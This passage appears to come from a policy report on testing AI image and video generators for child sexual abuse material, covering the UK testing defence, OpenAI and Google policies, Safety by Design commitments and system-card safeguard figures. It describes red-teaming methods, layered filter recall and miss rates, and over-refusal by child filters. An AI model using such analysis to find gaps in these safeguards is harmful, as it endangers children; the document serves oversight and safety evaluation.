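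The UK has chosen to approve testers individually. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* provides for a testing defence, a legal protection that lets authorised persons test whether a model can produce otherwise illegal material. The Secretary of State (the responsible minister) may make regulations creating the defence and then authorise particular persons to test under it. The section protects nobody until the minister has done both, and it does not require the minister to do either.

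The Act does not restrict who may apply. A developer, charity, university or public body could be eligible, although the regulations could narrow this. Mai and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describe the scheme as one for approved organisations.

An authorised person may test a technology for two purposes. One is to investigate whether somebody made or adapted it to create prohibited material, as police would with a seized file. The other is to find out whether it can create such material, whatever its maker intended, which is what a mainstream developer needs to know. The defence can also cover activities "in connection with" testing, which might include storing the results or passing them to a colleague. Because training is not testing, it is less clear that the defence would cover training a model on the results to make it safer.

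Section 112 lists the offences to which the defence can apply. For England and Wales they include making, sharing and possessing indecent images of children, possessing prohibited images such as drawings, possessing a manual on abuse, and the new image-generator offence. Several of the listed offences also concern adults, including creating or requesting fake intimate images, possessing extreme pornography and sending indecent messages over a public network. This breadth is useful because a tester can't be sure which kind of illegal image a model will produce. Scotland and Northern Ireland have parallel lists, and the minister must consult their governments on matters within their powers.

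The list does not include the separate offence covering generators of intimate images of adults. A tester who held a nudification app could therefore have the section 111 defence for the child offence but would need another defence for the adult one. The minister can add offences to the list by regulation.

The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation and allow the minister to vary, suspend or withdraw it. They can make breaking a condition a crime punishable by a fine. They can also set fees to recover the government's costs, which might burden a small charity more than a large developer. The Act doesn't mention secure storage, deletion or staff welfare, so any rules on these will have to come from the regulations or the conditions.

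Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, before the image-generator offence. But in November, Mai and colleagues reported that the government was still implementing the defence. Nobody could yet rely on it, and Mai and colleagues concluded that neither the UK nor the US offered researchers a widely available, lawful way to study whether systems can generate CSAM.

The image-generator offence will have its own defences. One covers people who prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Others cover the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, including people who assist Ofcom with its online safety work. An expert helping Ofcom could therefore hold a suspect tool, but would need separate protection for any images it produced, because these defences apply only to the image-generator offence.

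The British scheme can't change foreign law. If an authorised tester in London sends a request to a model running in Virginia, the image may be created on an American server, where the company has no equivalent defence. The scheme will probably work best for open-weight models, which testers can run on their own computers in the UK.

### Permission or obligation

Section 111 permits testing but gives the minister no power to make a developer apply. Companies therefore have some reason not to test. A company that tests its model and finds a serious weakness has a record of it, and the EU's AI Act requires the company to fix any bypass it learns about. A competitor that never tests has less to explain unless something goes wrong. The companies most likely to volunteer are also those that already take the problem seriously.

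A general duty to generate test images would require every image start-up to produce AI-generated CSAM, greatly increasing the number of people who make and store it. Small developers may have no secure facilities and nobody trained to do the work.

As a middle course, Kale and colleagues want lawmakers to require child-safety risk assessments before a system is deployed, and separately to let vetted institutions test whether models can produce CSAM. Only a few organisations would then generate images. They also want assurance that commercial pressures such as product deadlines do not influence the results, which favours outside testers over the developer's own staff.

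This seems better than either alternative, though it depends on the vetted institutions having enough capacity. If only two organisations in the country can test and forty models are waiting, developers will press to release without a result. Lawmakers would also need to decide what happens to an open-weight model after a good result, since anyone can then modify it.

### Risks that remain

Looking at the images can harm testers even if they have a legal defence. Kale and colleagues cite well-documented psychological harm, including trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder, among content moderators, police officers and people who label training data. Red teamers also face the strain of trying to think like an abuser.

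Software can write many of the test requests and blur the results, so that fewer people see fewer images. Some human testers are still necessary, because image models react unpredictably to unusual requests and offenders keep finding new methods that an automated test may not anticipate. Little research exists on how well measures such as blurring protect these testers. Studying that would require the cooperation of AI companies and red-teaming firms, which may see no benefit in taking part.

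Storing test results is risky because a folder of successful test images is a collection of CSAM, which a thief or a dishonest employee could copy. Deleting each image as soon as software has scored it would reduce that risk, but then nobody could check the scores. It is also unclear how American companies' duty to report CSAM to NCMEC should apply to images they made on purpose. A federal safe harbour would need to settle that question, if only to keep test results from cluttering the reports that investigators use to find children.

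The hardest problem with testing is that whenever a safeguard fails, the model produces a new abusive image. Mai and colleagues regard generating such an image as revictimisation in itself. The revictimisation is clearest when the image shows a real child or when the model was trained on images of known victims.

The number of images a test produces depends on how often the model fails and how precisely the tester wants to measure this. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 requests, a tester needs about 30,000 requests without a failure. A very safe model would pass without producing any images, but one that failed 5% of the time would produce about 1,500 over the full series. Stopping at the first failure avoids producing so many and still shows that the model can produce CSAM, but it gives only a very rough estimate of how often. An authorisation could sensibly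 cap the number of images, though this would make the measurements less precise.

Testers then have to decide whom to tell. In computer security, researchers usually tell the manufacturer about a flaw and delay publication until it is fixed. Mai and colleagues doubt this will work here. No central body coordinates such reports for generative AI, and the operator of a nudification service profits from the capability the researcher has found. Telling the operator may only help it avoid detection, while publishing the details could help offenders.

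These drawbacks are a reason to use authorised tests sparingly. Mai and colleagues propose that an authorised organisation could repeat an experiment that other researchers had run with lawful proxies, to check whether the results hold for the real material. This might need relatively few images.

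## What developers' own policies promise

Anyone who wants to test a service first has to know what its developer has promised. Company bans tend to be broader than criminal law, and a few restrict images that anyone may lawfully request. Rules about what users may do are very different from promises about what the model will do, and companies often publish the two separately.

### Rules for users and rules for models

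OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit customers from using its services for CSAM "whether or not any portion is AI generated", "sexualizing children", or anything else that supports the sexual abuse or exploitation of anyone under 18. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, says the model itself should never produce sexual content involving minors, "whether fictional or real".

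A user who obtains a forbidden picture has broken OpenAI's usage policies, but OpenAI has not, even though the picture shows that its model fell short of the Model Spec. A company could therefore have a very strict usage policy and a model that complied with every abusive request, as long as it closed the accounts afterwards.

Sexual content involving minors is the only kind of content that OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits in all circumstances. The model may translate or summarise some other dangerous material if the user supplies it, because the user already has it, and it may produce erotica or gore where an artistic or scientific context justifies it. Neither exception applies to sexual content involving minors. The rule also has the highest level of authority, so a business that builds an app on the model can't switch it off.

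The Spec is a target, however. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the present, and that the company's models do not yet fully match it. Training can lag behind a change in the text, or teach a model something its developers did not intend. The Spec also covers only the model, not the filters and account bans around it. Under a strict reading, the model fails the Spec if it draws a prohibited picture that a monitor then blocks, but nobody outside the company would know.

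Google also has separate rules for users and for its model. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids users to generate or distribute content that "relates to child sexual abuse or exploitation". According to the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page, attempts also count as violations, and Google notifies users once it has confirmed a violation. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* state that Gemini should not generate outputs that "exploit or sexualise children".

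Google says it aspires to these guidelines and warns that Gemini may sometimes violate them, especially when a prompt is challenging. The warning is candid, and probably applies to every company's model. But a promise that allows for occasional failures without a stated limit is almost impossible to break, because it is consistent with one bad picture or a thousand.

### Where the bans begin

The four documents agree on the central case, a realistic sexual image of a child, but they differ or contain nothing specific on related cases.

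| | OpenAI, users | OpenAI, model | Google, users | Google, Gemini app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn children | Not mentioned | Covered if "fictional" includes drawings | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Sexualised but clothed | Covered | Depends on what counts as "sexual content" | Probably covered as "exploitation" | Covered |
| Uploaded photographs of real children | General ban, plus a ban on non-consensual intimate content | Covered, with no exception for material the user supplies | General ban, plus a ban on non-consensual intimate imagery | General ban |
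| Fiction | Sexual roleplay involving minors banned | Covered | Artistic exceptions possible | Google considers artistic context |
| Education | Exceptions only for approved partners | Allowed if factual and non-graphic | Exceptions possible | Google considers educational context |

The gap on drawings matters most in the United States, where some sexual drawings of invented children are legal. Both companies ban sexualising children and would very likely treat a sexualised cartoon of a child as a violation, but neither company's rules clearly mention cartoons.

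The policies' wording is broad enough to cover pictures of clothed children, but it is hard to apply. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) distinguishes CSAM, which shows sexually explicit conduct or is otherwise lewd, from child sexual exploitation material, a wider category that includes any image, video or audio that sexualises a child. OpenAI committed in 2025 to preventing both, so a picture can break its rules without any nudity. But none of the four policy documents defines where sexualisation starts. A photograph of a young gymnast in a leotard can be an ordinary sports picture, but a different pose or camera angle can sexualise it. Two trained reviewers could disagree about such a picture and both could defend their answer from the text.

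None of the child-safety rules makes an exception for consent, so consent doesn't make a sexual edit of a child's uploaded photograph acceptable. Consent does matter for innocent edits. OpenAI forbids using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Sora's later rules for family photographs also required consent, but OpenAI did not say what its stricter limits on pictures of children allowed.

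OpenAI and Google differ most over fiction and education. OpenAI prohibits stories that put minors in sexual or abusive situations and bans users who try to get them. Its Model Spec permits sex education, other factual discussion, and non-graphic accounts of abuse, such as a survivor's. In the Spec's example, a user asks for a story that sexualises a school pupil. The model should refuse, and may offer to write about the psychological and legal consequences instead.

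Google reserves the right to make exceptions to its policy for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. This clause comes at the end of the policy and does not exclude child safety. Google surely doesn't mean to permit illegal images as art, and the same policy bans illegal activity. But artists can't tell from the clause whether they may generate lawful material, such as a non-explicit drawing for a graphic novel about abuse. When Google added the clause, it announced in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the update would not change how it enforced its rules, so the clause may describe an existing practice.

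### Ordinary pictures of children

The four documents permit ordinary pictures of children, such as a birthday party, a family portrait or a picture-book illustration, unless they sexualise or exploit the child or break another rule. This is inferred from what the companies prohibit, since they do not publish a list of what they allow. Their products can also be stricter than their policies. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an OpenAI staff member explained why the company had relaxed several of its image rules, but wrote that it had chosen tighter guardrails in decisions involving younger users.

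Google's video generator, Veo, had one of the strictest product rules. Google Cloud's documentation for business customers lists a safety filter that rejects any request to depict children, however innocent, unless the customer has changed a setting for generating people and Google has put the project on an approved list. The error message includes a code showing that the child filter blocked the request.

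The filter also affects animation. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Request allowlist access for Veo person generation (minors)*, a film-maker asks for approval because the filter blocks the main character of an animated short, an invented child in a claymation style. The film-maker could not have learned of this restriction from Google's published usage policy, which doesn't mention drawn or animated children.

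In *Content policy clarification*, another developer, Julie, asks whether Google's policy allows a business she is planning, a French online shop that would turn parents' photographs of their own children into framed superhero illustrations. She also asks whether realistic and illustrated results face different limits, and whether she can have confirmation in writing. She had already tested the idea with 24 requests using pictures of her own children, and no filter blocked any of them.

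The reply, apparently from Google's staff, was that her plan "generally complies" with the policy. Google does not approve individual projects, so she was responsible for complying. The reply didn't say whether realistic pictures faced stricter limits, only that Google applies "additional safety filters where necessary".

Julie had said that parents would give explicit consent. Google set one condition, asking her to make sure that customers held the intellectual property rights to their photographs. Parents often don't own the copyright in a school portrait, because the photographer keeps it. Read strictly, the condition would exclude many school portraits, which are among the most common pictures parents have of their children, for a reason unrelated to child safety.

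Her test also gives her little protection. If the filters wrongly blocked one request in twenty, all 24 requests in her test would still succeed about 29% of the time. At that rate, a shop with a thousand orders would have to disappoint around fifty customers without being able to explain why.

In *Request allowlist access for personGeneration*, a Brazilian company with nearly the same idea as Julie's asks Google to approve its use of the same image model for personalised picture books. It also asks whether a forum post is enough to start a review or whether there is a form. Julie had mentioned no approval, and her requests worked. The two may have been using the model through different Google products with different settings, a difference that a small business would have to discover for itself.

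OpenAI gives its business customers longer guidance, but most of it is advice. It makes them responsible for their users' conduct and suggests measures they might "consider", such as a risk assessment before launch, but notes that these are not a universal standard of care. OpenAI's general moderation tool can check both text and pictures, but its category for sexual content involving minors works only on text, which developers of image apps could easily miss. A company that wants to check pictures for CSAM needs a dedicated detector. If a customer's users try to generate abuse material, OpenAI notifies the customer and gives it a chance to ban them. OpenAI cuts off apps where the problem persists.

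### The Safety by Design commitments

In April 2024, before most of these documents took their present form, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit network for people working on responsible technology, persuaded several large AI companies to accept common "Safety by Design" principles on child safety. Safety by Design means considering abuse while building a product, instead of adding protections after someone has misused it. Thorn argued that companies should test their models for abuse because if they don't, "bad actors will do so regardless".

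There are nine commitments, three for each stage of a model's life:

- **Develop:** keep abuse material out of the training data, and deal with the danger of training on pictures of children alongside adult sexual content; stress-test the model repeatedly; mark generated content so that others can trace its origin even if somebody tries to remove the mark.
- **Deploy:** protect products from abusive content and conduct; host models responsibly; encourage developers to take ownership of safety.
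- **Maintain:** avoid spreading access to harmful tools; invest in research; fight abuse material on the company's own platforms.

The commitments therefore go beyond refusal. They apply to companies that train their own models, to companies that host or search for other people's models, and to open-weight releases. Thorn acknowledged that the document left out app stores, domain registrars and companies that rent out computing power.

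The latest progress report, in *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), covers April 2024 to April 2025 and lists eleven committed companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. The list does not include xAI, Midjourney, Runway, Hugging Face or Inflection, although the last two appear with Thorn on the title page of the 2024 guidelines.

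Some signatories accepted only the principles, while others also accepted a more detailed list of measures. All of them agreed to publish their progress by answering Thorn's survey, pointing to reports they had already published, or both. Those that answered the survey could choose whether Thorn would compare their answers with their commitments and list what was missing. A company could therefore meet its reporting commitment without anyone comparing its actions with its promises.

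The answers on training data show how uneven the result is.

| Company | What it reported | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It was setting up hash matching and had begun to use a general filter for adult content | How much it had filtered out |
| Google | It filters at several stages, and in 2025 found and reported some CSAM | How many images it found |
| Meta | It filters research data, apart from datasets that people have fully reviewed or that come from platforms it trusts | Any figures |
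| Metaphysic | It audited all its datasets and found no CSAM | A figure for its age-estimation tools, which it called weaker than its nudity detection |
| Mistral AI | It audited all its datasets, and removes all nudity from images | The accuracy of its classifiers |
| Civitai and Invoke | They train no models of their own | Nothing, since the commitment did not apply |
| Amazon and Microsoft | Links to their own publications | Answers to the survey |

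According to Portnoff and Simpson, Meta's exception for trusted platforms depends partly on whether a platform's terms prohibit CSAM and whether it says publicly that it looks for and removes such material. One company can therefore skip filtering because another has promised to remove CSAM. If the promise isn't kept, the material can end up in the first company's training data.

Anthropic and Mistral AI gave detailed answers, but they are less important here because neither offered an image or video generator of its own. Mistral AI bought image generation from Black Forest Labs, which is not among the eleven. Users of a signatory's product could therefore be relying on a model whose developer had made none of these commitments. Portnoff and Simpson correctly found no gap between what Civitai and Invoke promised about training data and what they did, but only because neither company had any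 training data to clean.

Thorn's own summary of the first year, *Safety by Design* (2025), reports that the companies blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content, removed hundreds of models built to create abuse imagery, and showed users millions of warnings. These totals can't support Thorn's conclusion that the approach works when companies apply it rigorously. Nobody has published how many attempts got through, and a service that attracts more offenders will block more attempts even if its filters are poor. Thorn also relied on the companies' own figures without verifying them.

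Its list of shortcomings is more informative, since neither Thorn nor the companies had any reason to exaggerate them:

- General filters for adult content can miss abuse material, so companies need detectors designed for it. Anthropic had reported using a general filter.
- More companies need a way to prevent concept fusion.
- Hardly any open-source releases include marks that show where an image came from.
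- Developers of open-weight models should carry over the safeguards they use for closed ones, including documented tests for misuse.
- Websites that host models do not consistently check uploads first, and search engines do not consistently remove nudification tools from their results.

The reporting has also become less frequent. Thorn and All Tech Is Human had recommended that every company report every three months, but *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025) records that only Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic were doing so, while the large companies had agreed only to annual reports. Thorn has since moved to annual reporting "for all companies who choose to participate". It has also worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on a new safety protocol that extends the principles. Thorn hopes that technical standards of this kind will let outside auditors check companies'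 practices, since the 2025 report included no such audit.

### OpenAI's Child Safety Blueprint

OpenAI made another set of proposals in April 2026 in *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI*, known as the Child Safety Blueprint. In it, the company asked states for a safe harbour for testing. OpenAI says in *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* that the text reflects feedback from NCMEC, Thorn and an alliance of state attorneys general.

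Two of its three parts, on new state laws and better reports to NCMEC, concern other people's work at least as much as OpenAI's. The third recommends that AI systems refuse prohibited requests, detect when a user keeps rephrasing a request to get past a refusal, and slow that user down or pass the case to a person. It also recommends that companies keep adapting their safeguards as patterns of misuse change.

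All of this is sensible, and large services already do much of it. But the Blueprint sets no failure rate, deadline or test for refusals. It addresses its recommendations to providers in general, so it is unclear which of them OpenAI itself is promising to follow. The section on reporting is much more precise. A good report should include the prompt and the file where available, identify the suspected user, and state whether the image is known or suspected to be AI-generated. NCMEC staff could check a report against that list in a few minutes, but they have no comparable standard for checking whether a system follows the refusal recommendations.

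Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown, the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah, welcomed the Blueprint in its foreword but wrote that a voluntary framework depends on "the specificity of its commitments" and on companies' willingness to be held accountable. By that standard, the part about generation is weak. Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, was harsher in its *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), calling the proposals "half-measures" meant to calm public anger. OpenAI's earlier Model Spec makes a firmer promise about refusal than the Blueprint does.

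### What an outsider could check

Google's restriction on Veo is probably the most testable promise in these documents. A researcher without approval could request a hundred innocent scenes with children and a hundred similar scenes with only adults, then count how often the child filter blocked each type. The requests are lawful, the rule is clear, and the error code shows which filter acted. This would measure how well the filter recognises children, but not how well Google recognises sexual content or what happens once a customer has approval.

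Google Cloud distinguishes between a refusal by one of its image models, which usually comes with a written explanation, and a block by a safety filter, which returns a different signal. Developers who use the service through code can therefore tell the two apart, but someone using an app may see only that no image has appeared.

The permissions are easier to test than the bans. The Model Spec allows factual, non-graphic sex education, so a teacher can ask for it and see whether the model refuses. Google "generally" permits family illustrations, so Julie's 24 requests were in effect a small test of over-refusal. Anyone can also check some of the Safety by Design commitments, for example by looking for a mark of origin in an ordinary generated picture or seeing whether a search engine still lists nudification sites.

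The central promise is that the model will never produce sexual content involving minors. OpenAI states it very clearly, and a single counterexample would disprove it, but outsiders can't lawfully test it with images. Google's version for Gemini has the same legal problem and also allows for exceptions and occasional failures. Outsiders usually can't check promises about training data either, because few companies let anyone see the data.

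Company terms also restrict lawful tests. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards, and Google bans manipulating a model to bypass its safety filters, so a researcher who used only legal stand-ins could still lose access. OpenAI can exempt particular partners from some of its rules, but it decides which partners and on what conditions.

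## Developers' tests of their own safeguards

Developers can see much more of how their safeguards work than outside researchers can. Before releasing a generator, a company can send it thousands of hostile requests, examine all the output and work out which safeguard would have stopped each failure. OpenAI and Google publish some of this work in system cards or model cards. OpenAI's cards contain far more figures than Google's, but hardly any of OpenAI's figures concern children.

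### Scoring a safety stack

A test usually has four steps:

1. Collect prompts that are likely to make the model break the developer's policy.
2. Generate an image or video from each prompt.
3. Have a person or an AI model grade the results against the policy.
4. Run the safeguards over the prompts and results, and count how many violations they would have caught.

To measure recall properly, the developer has to let the model generate a picture for every prompt in the second step. If a filter blocked a prompt, nobody would know whether the picture would have broken the rules.

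OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes three sources of prompts for testing the image generator that ChatGPT gained in March 2025. OpenAI recruited vetted outsiders from its Red Teaming Network and from Scale AI, a data company, and turned thousands of their adversarial conversations into a test it could rerun automatically. It also generated thousands of synthetic conversations from its policies and assembled text prompts meant to resemble real use. It scored the system once with only the filters that block prompts and images, and once with the chat model also able to refuse.

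| Prompts | Safeguards | Avoided unsafe output | Avoided over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teamers | Blocking only | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| Human red teamers | Blocking and refusals | 97.1% | 85.6% |
| Synthetic conversations | Blocking only | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| Synthetic conversations | Blocking and refusals | 97.5% | 83.0% |
| Realistic scenarios | Blocking only | 92.9% | 99.6% |
| Realistic scenarios | Blocking and refusals | 93.2% | 99.3% |

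On the red teamers' prompts, refusals cut unsafe output from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised over-refusal from 5.9% to 14.4%. On the realistic scenarios, refusals barely changed either figure. A developer that tuned its system only on hostile prompts would overestimate both how much refusals reduce unsafe output and how much they increase over-refusal.

Oddly, the system produced unsafe output more often on the realistic scenarios (about 7% of the time) than on the red teamers' prompts. OpenAI doesn't explain why. It took the scenarios from its safety categories, so they presumably contain many more risky requests than everyday traffic does, and the 7% is not the share of everyday requests that produce unsafe output.

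### The ChatGPT Images 2.0 test

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, reports results separately for each layer of safeguards. OpenAI used 3,112 prompts designed to produce violating images across all the policy areas it tracks, such as violence and sexual content. It ran them in standard mode and in thinking mode, which reasons about a request and can search the web before generating an image. Thinking mode produced so few violations that OpenAI ran the prompts again, producing 6,944 images in total. An AI grader judged the images, and OpenAI used the consensus of ten judgements.

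| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations the image layer would have caught | 598 | 357 |
| Violations the prompt layer would have caught | 529 | 222 |
| Violations only the prompt layer would have caught | 60 | 49 |
| Violations either layer would have caught | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
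| Violations both layers would have missed | 27 | 58 |
| Safe output | 3,085 (99.1%) | 6,886 (99.2%) |

The prompt layer checks the request and the image layer checks the finished picture. Many violations would have triggered both layers, so their counts overlap. In standard mode, the image layer caught 598 of the 685 violations and the prompt layer caught another 60, for a total of 658.

OpenAI counts an output as safe if the grader found no violation or if either layer would have caught it. The unsafe share is therefore the share of images that break policy, multiplied by the share of those that both layers miss:

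- **Standard mode:** 22.0% × 3.9% = about 0.87%
- **Thinking mode:** 6.7% × 12.5% = about 0.84%

Standard mode makes many violating images, and its safeguards catch nearly all of them. Thinking mode makes far fewer, but the safeguards miss a larger proportion. These differences almost cancel out, and the remaining gap between 99.1% and 99.2% could easily be due to chance.

The lower recall in thinking mode may be due to subtler violations rather than worse filters. Its safe completions, which turn hostile requests into safe pictures, probably work best on blatant requests, which are also the easiest for a filter to catch, so the violations that remain would be the subtle ones. The prompt layer's results fit this explanation, since it caught 77% of violations in standard mode and only 48% in thinking mode.

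A company could reasonably treat standard and thinking modes as equally safe for most policies, but not for CSAM, because a blocked image has still been generated. Even if the prompt layer had stopped everything it recognised, standard mode would have produced 156 violating images (5.0% of the total) and thinking mode 242 (3.5%). The safe-output figure counts these images as safe if they are caught afterwards.

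The layers also tend to miss the same violations. In standard mode, the image layer missed 87 violations and the prompt layer missed 156. If these misses were unrelated, about 20 violations would have got past both layers, but 27 did. A company that tests its layers separately and multiplies their failure rates will therefore underestimate how often both fail.

All of these numbers depend on the grader. Running it ten times reduces random mistakes, but if it misses the same kinds of violating images as the safeguards, the test will count those images as safe. The Images 2.0 card also has no figure for over-refusal, even though a service that blocked every request would score 100% for safe output.

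### From test prompts to ordinary use

OpenAI warns that these results do not represent ordinary traffic. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that people create more than 3 billion images a week with the company's image models. Applying the 0.87% failure rate to all of them would give 26 million violating images a week, which is far too high because most people request ordinary images such as birthday cards and product photographs.

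A better estimate would require knowing what share of requests are hostile, which OpenAI doesn't publish. If one request in 100,000 were as hostile as the test prompts, the same failure rate would produce about 260 violating images a week, or about 26,000 if it were one in 1,000. These totals would include violations of every kind, and the test results can't be used to estimate how many would involve children.

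Real offenders may also be more or less skilled than the people who wrote the test prompts, and they can try repeatedly. Someone with a 0.87% chance of success on each attempt would have a 58% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, if the attempts were independent. Account bans should stop many people well before that, but a test that scores each prompt once doesn't measure how well bans work.

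In the card for Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports testing two new versions of the model against Images 2.0 on the same prompts. Images 2.0 showed the user an unsafe picture 1.64% of the time, and the new versions did so 1.09% and 1.41% of the time. OpenAI notes that none of these differences is statistically significant.

The 1.64% is nearly twice the failure rate in the Images 2.0 card, although the model is nominally the same. The prompts, the grading or the configuration had presumably changed, so the 0.87% from April and the 1.09% from September don't show that the new model was less safe.

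The Images 2.5 card also reports results by policy area. For sexual content, Images 2.0 failed 2.07% of the time and the new versions 0.52% and 1.04%. These percentages fit a set of just 193 prompts, with four failures for the old model and one and two for the new ones, so the apparent improvement rests on a difference of two or three failures. Only 10 to 15% of the sexual prompts ended in a safe picture, compared with more than 75% of prompts overall, so safety in this area depends heavily on blocking. Readers could distinguish prompts blocked before generation from pictures blocked afterwards in the Images 2.0 card, but the new card doesn't separate them.

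### The missing row

The Images 2.5 results have no row for sexual content involving minors. Neither does the September 2025 card for Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. The Images 2.5 results do include a row for "abuse", but OpenAI doesn't define the term.

To test Sora 2's safeguards, OpenAI ran thousands of adversarial prompts from red teaming through a "helpful-only" version of the model, which tries to fulfil requests without refusing. It graded the resulting videos, then tested whether the production safeguards would have blocked those that violated policy and allowed the rest.

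| Category | Recall | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity or sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 3.80% |
| Adult nudity or sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 3.00% |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 95.52% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 0.89% |

OpenAI does not say why it left out sexual content involving minors, but the most likely reason is the law. Testing this category by the same method would have required OpenAI to make an unrestricted model produce sexual videos of children, then grade the videos and keep them for later tests.

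OpenAI's treatment of biological weapons supports this explanation. For Images 2.0, it asked the model for pictures that might help a novice make dangerous substances, had a bioweapons expert check them, and tested its safety monitor on 772 images in this risk category. A company can lawfully generate and review infographics about toxins for such tests.

The law explains only some of the missing results. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 both mention "multiple evaluation stacks for higher-risk categories around minors", so OpenAI has run some tests and left out the results. It could lawfully report, for example, how often its age classifier misses a child in an innocent picture. It also withholds numbers for its biological test, where no such law applies, and says only that recall and precision were "comparable" to those of its text safeguards. OpenAI has since published results for its CSAM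 image classifier in a separate card, but a classifier's recall is only part of the end-to-end result.

The figures for adult sexual content can't substitute for figures on content involving minors. OpenAI applies stricter thresholds and additional classifiers to content involving minors, which should raise recall. But the safeguards may also have to recognise that a person is under 18, which they don't need to do for content that is prohibited at any age. Recall for content involving minors could therefore be above or below 96%.

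### Recognising children in 2024 and 2025

Two older OpenAI system cards give figures on minors, but these measure how well a classifier recognises a child in an innocent picture. For the first Sora in December 2024, the classifier had 98% recall and 81% precision on realistic children. Three months later, OpenAI adapted the classifier for GPT-4o's image generator, to sort uploaded pictures into realistic children, realistic adults and pictures with no realistic person. It had 97% recall and 80% precision for children on a set of almost 4,000 images.

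The two classifiers scored almost the same on these measures but made very different mistakes. The Sora classifier mistook 2.6% of realistic images of adults for children, and most of its false alarms were drawings and cartoons of children. The GPT-4o classifier correctly labelled 77.6% of 919 realistic images of adults, and OpenAI's other figures imply that it mistook nearly all the rest, about 200, for children.

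OpenAI had deliberately tuned the classifier to label borderline cases as "child". At launch, OpenAI did not let anyone edit uploaded photographs of children, so an adult who looked young might be unable to edit a picture of themselves. The comparison with Sora is rough, because one set may have contained more young-looking adults than the other.

OpenAI tested the recognition of sexual content separately, using about 200 violating examples of nudity and suggestive content for the first Sora. The checks on prompts and uploads caught 97.25% of them, and the figure after the checks on finished videos was 97.59%, a difference of about one example. OpenAI published one result for recognising children and another for recognising nudity, but none for pictures where the system has to recognise both. Multiplying the two results would not give a reliable estimate, because the two classifiers may well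 fail on the same pictures.

### Google and other developers

Google DeepMind publishes model cards that describe its safety tests but mostly omit the results. *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) both list child sexual abuse material and exploitation first among the content that the company's policies aim to prevent. Both mention automated and human evaluations during training, red teaming by specialists, and "trust assurance" evaluations by people outside the development team.

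Neither card includes any safety figures, although both have detailed tables on picture quality. The card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image compares the model with its rivals at drawing infographics, with a margin of error, but gives no rate for how often the model produces prohibited images.

The card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image refers readers to its base model's card for further safety details. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports that the base model "satisfied required launch thresholds" for child safety, which the company's expert teams had developed. This is better than no result, since it means that Google sets a standard a model has to meet before release, but readers can't judge a pass without knowing the threshold. The pass also may not apply to images, since the base model's card dates from December 2025 and the image generator's from February 2026, according to Google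 DeepMind's *Model cards*.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), which covers a video generator released through the Gemini app and YouTube, has even less on this subject. The version published in May describes human and automated red teaming and a review before release, but doesn't mention children. Google said it would share capability evaluations when it offered the model to developers, but made no similar promise about safety results.

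Runway also says it tests its models before release, "to the extent legally permissible", checking text, image, video and audio for ways a user might produce CSAM or other sexual content involving minors. xAI does not appear to have published a comparable card for Grok Imagine, its image and video generator.

Even a detailed card goes out of date quickly. By late November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already listed a card for ChatGPT Images 2.6, and Google's list included newer image and video generators too.

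### Red teaming within the law

A company that can't ask its model for a prohibited image can still test for weaknesses in other ways. In its July 2026 guidance, the Tech Coalition recommends that specialists in child safety and law first decide which risks testers may examine directly and which need a lawful proxy or an "adjacent" scenario. Testers should then imitate real misuse as closely as the law allows, including in several languages and over several steps, because a fixed list of single prompts may miss new tactics. The company should use any misuse it discovers after launch to inform the next round of tests.

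A lawful test can still produce an illegal image by accident. The Tech Coalition says companies must report such images to NCMEC or the relevant authority, and advises them to agree on a procedure in advance. It has written a template for these reports, which explains that the image came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim. This should help investigators set such reports aside.

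Human red teamers can discover kinds of failure that nobody had thought of, but their results aren't a representative sample. Automated tests cover far more prompts and produce better statistics, but may be less effective at finding new ways to get around the safeguards.

Outside testers in nine countries worked through more than 15,000 generations from OpenAI's first Sora model between September and December 2024, while the company was still changing the safeguards. They found gaps in the filters for both uploads and outputs, and OpenAI used these findings to adjust its filters and thresholds. Before OpenAI released Sora 2, red teamers also tested "youth safety" policies, and the company again used their findings to tune the safeguards.

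If a company tests its filters on the same prompts it used to adjust them, the scores can overstate how well the filters block new prompts. OpenAI doesn't say whether it set aside some of the Sora 2 prompts for the final test.

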